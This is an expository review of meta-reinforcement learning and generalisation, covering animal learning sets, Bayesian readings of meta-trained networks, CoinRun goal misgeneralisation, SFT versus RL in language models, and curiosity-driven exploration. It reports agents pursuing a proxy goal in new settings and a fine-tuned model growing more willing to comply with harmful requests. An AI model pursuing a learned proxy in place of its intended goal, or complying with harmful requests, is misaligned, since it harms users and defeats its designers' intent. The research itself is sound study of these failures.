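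But many training runs failed. With the best settings, 43% of runs of the more reliable design and 26% of runs of a simpler design reached top performance. Wang and colleagues made this comparison after 100,000 problems, whereas Harlow's monkeys had 344. Part of the difference is that the network also had to learn to see and aim its view, which the monkeys could already do.

### A proposal about the brain

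Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns in the same two ways. In the standard theory, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. In their proposal, this is the slow process. Over many related tasks, it adjusts the connections in the prefrontal network until the network can learn from rewards through changes in its activity alone. In their simulations, the learning rate for the connection weights was 0.00005, while the rates that best described the trained network's behaviour within a task were orders of magnitude higher.

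One of their six simulations repeated Harlow's experiment with six trials per problem. The learning curves closely resembled the monkeys' at successive stages of training, but the published curves average only the 14 networks, out of 50, that reached the highest performance. Medin's model also produced realistic curves without a recurrent network, so the resemblance is weak evidence about the mechanism. The proposal does fit the blue jays, which kept their learning sets far longer than the answer to the current problem, because a network would hold the procedure in its connections and the answer in activity that fades.

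Experiments on the brain give more direct support. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, 2023) separated the two processes in a task with repeated reversals. Improvement from session to session depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on the region's ongoing activity.

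Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded prefrontal neurons in four rats as the rats learned a rule about food in a maze with three patches, each with two food ports. Each time a rat moved to the other port in the same patch, that port's chance of giving food fell by 80%, and the chances recovered only when the rat went to a different patch. At first the rats usually stayed until the food ran low. After several days they often left a patch straight after finding food, because they had learned that the food was about to run out.

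The neural activity changed in a similar way. Sun and colleagues could use it to estimate how attractive switching patches was to the rat. Early in training, food lowered this estimate, but later the estimate rose even after food. The recordings fit the idea that slow learning reshapes a faster process, although Sun and colleagues did not examine the connections between neurons. The rats also show that training can make an animal quicker to give up something that still works.

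### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian reasoning starts from how common each possibility is and updates these proportions as evidence arrives. A meta-trained network can learn to act as if it did this, though nobody programs it to.

Suppose a network picks an object in a Harlow problem and finds food. In normal training, the food stays with that object for the rest of the problem, so choosing it again always succeeds. Now suppose the experimenter moves the food to the other object after the first trial in 60% of the problems. Among 1,000 problems in which the network found food on the first trial, switching succeeds in 600 and staying in 400, so the network learns to switch. It learns this without calculating the odds, because problems with a given history already occur in the right proportions during training, and the RL algorithm only has to strengthen whichever choice earned more reward.

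In general, after history h, the best action a is the one that maximises

Σ P(m | h) × Q(m, h, a)

summed over the possible tasks m. Here P(m | h) is the probability of being in task m given the history, and Q is the total reward to expect from then on after taking that action in that task. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives the theory behind this reading. On this view, a trained tendency to explore, stay or switch is a summary of the training distribution. It reflects how often exploring, staying or switching paid off there, and how much time was left to benefit.

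In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on prediction and bandit tasks where they could compare networks with the best possible Bayesian agent. The networks and the Bayesian agents behaved alike and had similar internal structure, in that each could approximately simulate the other. The researchers also showed that further meta-training does not change an agent that is already Bayes-optimal.

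But training may not get that far. Duan and colleagues compared their network on bandits with the Gittins index, a method that is Bayes-optimal when a problem continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, the network earned an average total reward of 6.7 and the Gittins index 6.6. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When they instead trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, it matched the index. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one RL had found.

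This interpretation remains an idealisation for complicated tasks. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) discuss VariBAD, a method that makes a network represent its uncertainty about which task it is in. It explored almost optimally in a simple grid world, but they point out that nobody has proved or demonstrated this for more sophisticated sets of tasks.

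### When the task comes from outside the distribution

A tendency that summarises the training tasks can be wrong for other tasks. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each of 10 steps. The familiar lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 every time in a fraction p of tasks and nothing in the rest. An agent that always uses the familiar lever gets 5. An agent that tries the other lever once, and keeps using it only if it gives a reward, gets 10p + 4.5(1 − p) on average, which is more than 5 if p is above 1/11. With T steps the threshold is 1/(T + 1), so in longer tasks the unfamiliar lever is worth trying at smaller values of p.

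| Share of tasks in which the unfamiliar lever pays | Always use the familiar lever | Try the other lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.00 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 4.78 |
| 30% | 5.00 | 6.15 |

A network trained where the share is 30% learns to try the unfamiliar lever. In a world where the share is 2%, it keeps trying the lever and loses 0.39 per task. Its memory of each failure is erased before the next task. A network trained where the share is 5% learns to leave the lever alone, and it misses out on 1.15 per task in a world where the share is 30%. This second mistake is harder to correct because an agent that never tries the lever gets no evidence that it should.

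Wang and colleagues tested this by training some networks on pairs of linked levers, whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 1, and others on pairs with independent chances. With linked levers, if the left one often gives a reward, the right one rarely does, so there is no need to check it. With independent levers, this inference can be wrong. If the left lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the right one 90%, a network trained on linked levers may settle on the left. All the networks trained on linked levers did worse on independent levers than networks trained on independent ones. On linked levers, the networks trained on independent levers did worse, because they had not learned to use the link.

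Other results from the same experiment don't fit so neatly. Wang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the linked pairs. In easy pairs, one lever paid 90% of the time and the other 10%, while in hard pairs they paid 60% and 40% of the time. Networks trained on easy pairs did about as well on hard pairs as networks trained on those, and perhaps slightly better, but networks trained on hard pairs did relatively poorly on easier ones.

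The Bayesian reading does not predict this difference, because the best policy is the same at every level of difficulty. Each payout from the left lever or failure of the right one counts as a point for the left, the opposite results count for the right, and the agent should always choose the side with more points. A network that had fully learned this policy on hard pairs would also do well on easy ones. More likely, the signal from hard pairs was so noisy that training stopped short of the best policy. Failures on new tasks can therefore come from incomplete training as well as from a mismatch between the distributions.

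Transfer can also be partial. Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on 5 × 5 mazes with two attempts each, then tested it on 9 × 9 mazes and allowed up to five attempts. It still found the target in at least about 96% of the larger mazes. But its second route was as short as its first or shorter in only 71.4% of them, compared with 91.7% of the small ones. The extra attempts did not help either. In small mazes the average route was shortest on the second attempt, the last one included in training, at 39.1 steps, and grew to 43.9 by the fifth.

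### DeepMind's adaptive agent

One response to narrow training is to train on a very large range of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world where objects combine according to rules. For example, bringing a yellow ball near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Some or all of the rules could be hidden, so the agent had to experiment. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. In training, AdA had one to six trials at each task and kept its memory from one trial to the next. The pool held 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 layouts and 500,000 sets of goals and rules.

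With its weights frozen, AdA did better on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks when it had more trials. It typically tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated that solution more efficiently. Although AdA had trained with several trials per task, when it had only one it scored as well as an agent that had always trained with single trials. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial at least as steeply as human players, although the humans reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores.

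Task selection mattered as well as size. Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA much, so the researchers used automatic methods to select tasks at the edge of its ability. Agents trained this way adapted much better than one trained on tasks picked at random. On the Bayesian reading, the distribution of selected tasks then shapes an agent's tendencies. Nobody chose this distribution directly, and it changes as the agent improves. Task variety also mattered. Agents trained on the full pool did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million tasks, and the larger of two networks benefited more.

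The 1,000 test tasks are in-domain because they came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The handwritten tasks test transfer further, but they use the same world and the same kinds of objects and rules. One of them, Spacer Tool, requires the player to use one object to move another. People solved it, but AdA did not. Such tool use is extremely rare in the training world, so even 25 billion tasks had given AdA little reason to try it.

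Researchers have since applied the approach to language models. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on a range of text games that require gathering information (*Training a Generally Curious Agent*, 2025). Jiang, Jiang and colleagues rewarded a model across repeated attempts at the same task (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025). Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general models increasingly show behaviour without special training that researchers once had to build in through meta-learning, though they add that it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning. The Bayesian reading is also harder to apply to such models, because nobody can list the tasks implicit in a huge body of text or say how often exploring helped in them.

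## Why training does not settle how a deep network behaves in new environments

A network can do badly on new tasks because its training stopped too soon. It can also do badly after fully mastering its training tasks, because many different policies would have mastered them equally well, and those policies can behave differently in new environments.

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could meet, but the training reward depends only on the situations that arise in training. Suppose a new environment contains ten situations that never arose in training, each with four possible actions. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to act in them. Policies that differ only in these situations earn the same training reward, so the reward does not determine which one the network learns. That depends on the network's architecture, the training algorithm, what the network had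 learned before, and the particular examples in its training data.

### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. A program generates the levels, so each is different, but in training the coin was always at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore led to the same actions and the same reward.

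When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles competently, so its skills had transferred even though it was heading for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They connect it to underspecification, a broader problem described by D'Amour and colleagues in 2020, in which many learnable patterns fit the training data equally well.

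Researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level to find out what it was heading for. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. Thus, in the same training run, the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to go right instead of to the coin, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

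In another test, the agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something else, such as the network's architecture.

A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. The agent had learned a policy that worked well when keys were scarce, which could be mistaken for a general tendency to hoard.

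A little extra variety in training could prevent the coin failure, which was close to complete without it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. Later, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with coins at the end got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Another agent, which kept learning in the test levels without rewards, did turn back for coins.

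### How many training levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues originally built CoinRun to measure how well agents handle new levels of the same kind (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They trained two types of network for the same number of steps on 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

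| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 500 levels, the two networks did almost equally well on those levels, but the deeper one solved about ten percentage points more of the new ones. When Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training, its performance on new levels improved more than with any of the standard methods against overfitting that they tried. Agents needed more variety in training to generalize in mazes than in CoinRun. Those trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them but only 68% of new ones, and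 the gap did not close until there were about 128,000 training mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on old ones, and larger networks generalised better. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. The researchers think this happened because easier levels taught the agents skills they could use on harder ones.

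In another experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the order was made random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Training on more levels helps only with features that vary between them. The standard agent in the 2023 coin study trained on 100,000 levels, but it could not have learned from any of them whether the coin or the right-hand end mattered. Similarly, long practice on a few fixed problems did not help Riopelle's monkeys learn new ones.

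### Uncertainty about the environment

A limited set of training environments also changes which policy is best. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary RL teaches it to rely on maps. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

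The environment is technically fully observed, because the map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot is uncertain how to read it. Several possible environments, with the otters in different places, fit everything the robot saw in training, and it cannot tell which one it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a game, which they call an epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process). Someone secretly draws one of the possible environments, according to how probable each is after training, and the agent must act in it. They prove that if the probabilities are right, an agent's expected reward in this game equals its expected reward in the real test. An agent following the best policy for the game generally uses the results of its earlier actions to work out which environment it is in. It may also hedge by taking actions it would never choose if it knew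 which environment it was in.

An experiment with pictures of clothing demonstrated the problem. An agent had to name the item in a picture, lost a point for each wrong answer, and kept guessing until it was right. An agent that knows all the training pictures never needs a second guess, so training teaches it nothing about what to do after a mistake. On new pictures, a standard RL agent that guessed wrongly repeated the same answer at every step. Two modified agents did as well as the standard agent in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other ruled out each wrong answer and tried the next most likely.

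Suppose an agent loses a point for each wrong guess and correctly estimates that a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress. If it has ten guesses and always says "shirt", it loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. If it tries shirt, coat and dress in turn, it loses only 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. An agent without memory cannot rule out its earlier wrong guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent should guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its estimates. Here it would say "shirt" 47% of the time and lose about 1.7 points on average, even with no limit on guesses.

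This is one reason the recurrent networks in the previous section could adapt, since they met so many new tasks in training that they had to learn what to do after failing. It also suggests why random actions helped in CoinRun. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding generic randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

One practical approximation is to train four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing, and combine them into one. With 200 training levels per game, this method did better on new levels than a standard algorithm in three of four Procgen games and equally well in the fourth. When trained on only 50 mazes, the standard algorithm got worse on new mazes as training continued and ended up worse than a random policy, while the combined policy avoided this decline.

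### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For language models, much of the debate has been about whether the training method decides how well they generalise. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". In both tasks, the instructions always stated the current rule.

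Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows results under the changed rules, as the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of individual navigation steps that were correct.

| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
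| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT clearly did damage here, but the evidence that RL generalises is weaker, at least in the card game, where RL added only about three points. RL's gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from an automatic checker. On the text version of the game, the gain was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.48 with one. The starting model mattered too. RL failed on a base model without SFT, whose rambling answers the checker could not score, and it could not restore generalisation in a model that had had too much SFT.

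Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of SFT on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They then gave the models new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, the models did almost as well as on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions.

As in the coin experiment, two policies earned the same score in training. The instructions never varied, so a model could either follow them or simply use the usual words for the moves. When Lin and colleagues replaced those words with random ones in each training example, SFT models handled unfamiliar instructions much better. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped them with harder puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or surpassed RL on these tasks.

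The length of training can also affect whether it appears to generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in some other areas and got worse in others. After eight passes, its score on a coding test had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, and on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%. Several abilities outside mathematics first fell and then recovered, so an experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not generalise.

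Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game. This raised its science score from 44.1% to 53.0% and its coding score from 37.5% to 43.8%, although the game involves neither subject. They suggest that the model had learned ways of working, such as backing out of a failed approach and checking results. If so, this comes close to transfer of a disposition, but a gain in skill could also explain the higher scores. Weaker models gained less and tended mainly to write longer answers. The trained models also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

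The most recent comparison, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines the amount of data. It points out that RL usually learns from several attempts at each problem, while SFT gets a single example. In its experiments, RL on mathematics raised a model's average score on other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse. The gap nearly disappeared when SFT had as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. SFT caught up when its data also included about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total number of attempts, perhaps because many of these contained useful steps.

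SFT did better than RL when 90% of the examples came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one. The worked reasoning that Lin and colleagues used also came from a model trained with RL on the same tasks. So these experiments show that imitation can pass on what RL has found, but not that the RL was unnecessary. Removing examples can also improve SFT data, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes such filtering to narrow the gap with RL in models that handle images.

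*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares maximising the probability p of a correct answer, as standard RL does, with maximising log p, the usual objective in supervised learning. A model that always answers correctly maximises both, but models that fall short of this may have improved on different problems depending on the objective. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so using log p multiplies the gradient by 100 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and by 2 for one it solves half the time.

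### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

The tests of SFT and RL mostly used questions with a single answer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (March 2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues tested models that act over many steps. They used RL to train two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. In WebShop the agent buys products online, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it makes items in a game, in AlfWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves through a simple grid.

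Within an environment, training on easy tasks greatly improved performance on hard ones. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The improvement in SearchQA was smaller, from 10.4 to 21.1. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones often gave the best results. Easy training also made the agents more direct, cutting the 3B model's average number of turns in BabyAI from 10.76 to 4.19.

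RL improved scores much less in environments where the model had not trained. On average, the 3B model gained about 51 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.32 in the others. The 7B model gained about 41 and 3.44. The gains varied widely around these averages, as the 7B model's scores show.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
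| No RL in these environments | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on SearchQA helped with WebShop, probably because both require good searches. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box, while the trained one searched for key details. Training on BabyAI seriously hurt performance in WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop does not provide. In BabyAI, an agent that relies on the list can earn the same reward as one that knows what it can do without it.

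Each of the other four kinds of training raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. These gains seem more likely to come from something the four have in common, perhaps practice at acting over many turns, than from four separate skills that happen to suit BabyAI. Xi and colleagues compared the trained models only with the original ones, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the transfer came from the content of each environment.

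Some failures resembled those of the clothing agent. In one SearchQA example, a model trained on AlfWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and giving the same answer. A model trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific and recovered. General practice as an agent in AlfWorld had not taught the first model to revise a failed search.

### Training on one environment after another

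Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, using all 20 ordered pairs. On average, the second round of training lowered the model's score in the first environment by only about two points. For instance, training in TextCraft after WebShop lowered its WebShop score from 86.5 to 86.3. But its TextCraft score fell whichever environment came second, and SearchQA training reduced it from 80.9 to 71.6. BabyAI training reduced its AlfWorld score from 92.0 to 85.6.

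Xi and colleagues write that the model also did at least as well in the second environment as if it had trained only there, but their detailed results are less favourable. It did better in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and never when the second environment was WebShop. When AlfWorld came first, the model scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 when it trained on BabyAI alone. These results show little sign of a learning set that would raise the final score in a new environment, although a model might still learn faster without ending up better.

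The second round of training could also remove transfer to environments the model had never trained in. Training on TextCraft had raised the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3, but training on BabyAI then lowered it to 23.0, below where it had started. The TextCraft score fell only from 80.9 to 74.9. A model can therefore keep most of what it learned in one environment while losing the benefit in others, and a test limited to the training environments would not show this.

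The order of training also affected performance in TextCraft, where the model scored 40.6 after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, compared with 25.0 after the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it good preparation for SearchQA, which gives little feedback. Training the model in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing all the tasks together, although longer sequences sometimes caused more forgetting in AlfWorld and SearchQA.

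## Exploration as a trained tendency

The word "exploration" covers three tendencies that training can change separately. Random variation means acting differently each time for no particular reason. Novelty seeking means pursuing whatever is unfamiliar, whether or not it is useful. Information gathering means finding out what a task requires and stopping once that is clear.

Exploration can refer to several different tendencies. Suppose three guests are looking for a tin opener in an unfamiliar kitchen. Ann opens drawers at random, sometimes the same one twice. Ben opens everything he hasn't yet seen inside, and continues after the tin opener has been found. Carla tries the drawer next to the cutlery and then asks the host. Counting the drawers each guest opened would not reliably distinguish them, but changing the conditions would. If the tin has a ring pull, Carla opens no drawers, because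 she doesn't need the opener. If there is a box of old photographs on the shelf, Ben may look through it and never open the tin. An experiment that rewards one of these tendencies has not necessarily trained the others, so it matters which one was rewarded and which one later appeared in other tasks.

### Animals rewarded for new or varied behaviour

In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park in Hawaii wanted to show audiences how they taught an animal something new. At each of four daily shows, they chose a new behaviour from a dolphin called Malia, blew a whistle when she did it, and gave her a fish. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) reports that Malia then began to produce new behaviours without prompting. She coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, swam in corkscrews, and drew lines in the silt with her fin.

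Gregory Bateson, who had written about learning to learn before Harlow did, helped bring this to the attention of the US Navy's research office. A grant let Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly repeat the procedure with a young, untrained dolphin called Hou, and they published the results in 1969 as "The creative porpoise". They counted any movement that was not part of normal swimming as new. Hou had to learn that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable" (Pryor, quoted in Kuczaj and Eskelinen).

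Progress was slow at first. When the trainers stopped rewarding one kind of leap, Hou repeated a pattern of leaping and circling 25 times in 12.5 minutes. They planned to reward a new behaviour in every session, but they sometimes had to reward old ones to keep her working. On the 16th day, Hou suddenly became very active and produced several movements the trainers had not seen before, although she also repeated one of them, a mid-air flip, 44 times. The trainers stopped after 33 sessions, when her behaviour had become too complex for them to describe reliably.

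The study is often cited as proof that reward can strengthen novelty itself, but Holth (2012) argues in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* that the original report leaves this conclusion questionable. Animals generally behave more variably when a reward they are used to stops coming, and Hou's trainers repeatedly stopped rewarding behaviours they had just rewarded. She might therefore have produced new movements without learning that new movements earn rewards.

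Page and Neuringer (1985) addressed this problem in experiments with pigeons. A pigeon pecked eight times, dividing the pecks between two keys as it liked, and got food only if the sequence differed from those from a set number of earlier trials. The pecking became highly varied. When the birds then got food just as often regardless of what they pecked, their pecking became much more repetitive. The birds missed as many rewards in both conditions, so missing rewards alone could not explain the variety.

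But the pigeons may have learned only to vary at random. In a similar experiment with four pecks, a sequence counted as varied if it differed from each of the previous three. There are 16 possible sequences, so a bird that pecked at random would succeed (15/16)³ of the time, or about 82%, without remembering earlier sequences or being attracted to new ones. Neuringer notes in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* that animals rewarded for varying sometimes behave almost randomly. The birds in the four-peck experiment also adjusted how often they varied or repeated sequences according to how often each brought food.

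Rewarding varied behavior can have unexpected results. Pryor and Chase describe an experiment in which budgerigars got food for calls that differed enough from their recent ones. Most birds changed or recombined their calls, but one met the requirement by pecking the wall.

Fewer studies have tested whether the tendency spreads to other behavior. Neuringer concludes that rewarding variability helps animals learn difficult new responses and solve problems, and may contribute to creativity. Random variation could explain these benefits, since an animal that tries many responses is more likely to hit on the right one. Weiss and Neuringer (2012), in *Reinforced variability enhances object exploration in shy and bold rats*, come closer to testing transfer between kinds of exploration, because they looked at how rats explored objects.

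Pryor and Chase also report that Hou later learned to leap over partitions to reach other dolphins, and that Malia once slid across six feet of wet pavement to tap a trainer on the ankle. But nobody had comparable untrained dolphins to compare them with. Trainers have since used similar methods with many species. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* describes a stricter version for bottlenose dolphins, in which starting with an old behaviour and adding others to it did not count.

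Goetz and Baer (1973) had a teacher praise preschoolers for each block shape they had not yet built that session. The children built more varied shapes, and less varied ones when the teacher praised repetition. As with the pigeons, this shows that reinforcement can control variety in the task being reinforced, but it doesn't show that the children developed a general preference for novelty.

### Curiosity in game-playing agents

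A programmer can reward novelty more directly than an animal trainer can. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict what an agent would see after its next action, and rewarded the agent in proportion to the squared error of the prediction. As the network got better at predicting familiar places, those places stopped yielding reward, so the agent got more reward by moving on.

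Computing this reward from raw images would make it misleading, because leaves moving in a breeze are always hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained another network to infer, from two successive views, which action the agent had taken between them. This network only needed to represent things that the agent's actions affected. The curiosity reward measured errors in predicting this representation, so the leaves had little effect on it.

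Agents trained with only this reward on the first level of Super Mario Bros got through more than 30% of it. They also learned to avoid enemies, probably because dying cut them off from new parts of the level. Pathak and colleagues then moved the agents to later levels, still without any reward from the game. The table shows the average distance they covered.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
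| Level 1 only | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| 1.5 million iterations on the new level only | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| Longer training on the new level only | 455.5 | 42.2 |

The agent trained on Level 1 did badly at first on Level 2, which is set at night and looks quite different. After more training on Level 2, it got further than an agent trained only on Level 2 for the same amount of time. Its lead over an agent trained on Level 2 for 3.5 million iterations was too small to mean much, given standard errors of more than 30.

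On Level 3 the agent did well straight away, but further training made it worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that it reached a point it could not get past. It could already predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually degenerated. They compare this to boredom. An agent seeking information would have had a reason to keep looking for a way through, but this agent's reward for novelty had run out.

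It is also unclear whether the agent carried over a tendency to seek novelty. The curiosity reward was part of training and played no role when the agent ran on Level 3 without further training. The policy it carried over included skills such as running, jumping and dodging enemies, which an agent trained on Level 1 to maximise the game's own score might have learned too. The same doubt applies to a 3D maze where agents had to find a vest. Agents that had first explored a different maze for the curiosity reward learned the new one faster and scored higher than those starting from scratch, but they had also learned to walk down corridors without getting stuck in corners.

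In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) repeated the approach in 54 environments. With much more training, their agents passed several Mario levels. What they learned on one level transferred strongly to another daytime level, but less well to one with night-time colours. Although curious agents weren't trained on game points, they outscored random agents in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the curious agents represented the screen. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers tend to put rewards where new things are.

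They also tested what happens when something novel is useless for the task. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. An agent that gathered information for the task would have had no reason to use it. But each change was unpredictable and caused by the agent's own action, so even the representation that ignored blowing leaves could not filter it out. Learning to reach the goal slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached it.

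### Paprika

Tajwar and colleagues wanted a language model to gather only the information a task requires, unlike agents that seek out everything they could learn. Their method, Paprika, uses ten groups of text tasks. In four of them, the model has to guess a hidden topic (twenty questions), a city, a five-letter word (Wordle) or a four-digit code (Mastermind). In Battleship and Minesweeper, it searches a grid. The model also handles customer service problems, solves murder mysteries, and works out the rule by which a row of cells changes. In the last group, a bandit problem, it has 20 pulls to find the best of several levers.

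The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, generated its own training data. For most tasks it made 20 attempts, with settings that encouraged variety. Tajwar and colleagues paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one, which had either failed or taken much longer. The model first learned to imitate 17,181 successful attempts, then trained on 5,260 pairs with a method that makes the actions in the better attempt more likely relative to those in the worse one. When the training data included all ten task groups, the model's average success rate rose by 47% of its original value, and its scores on standard tests of other abilities barely changed.

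To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left each group out of training in turn. Training only on the other groups raised the model's accuracy on the bandit problem from 42.25% to 62.25%. This is a large gain on a task that has little in common on the surface with murder mysteries or word games. But the test set contained only one bandit problem, and in games scored by a program, answers in the wrong format counted as failures, so some of the 20 points may come from following instructions more reliably.

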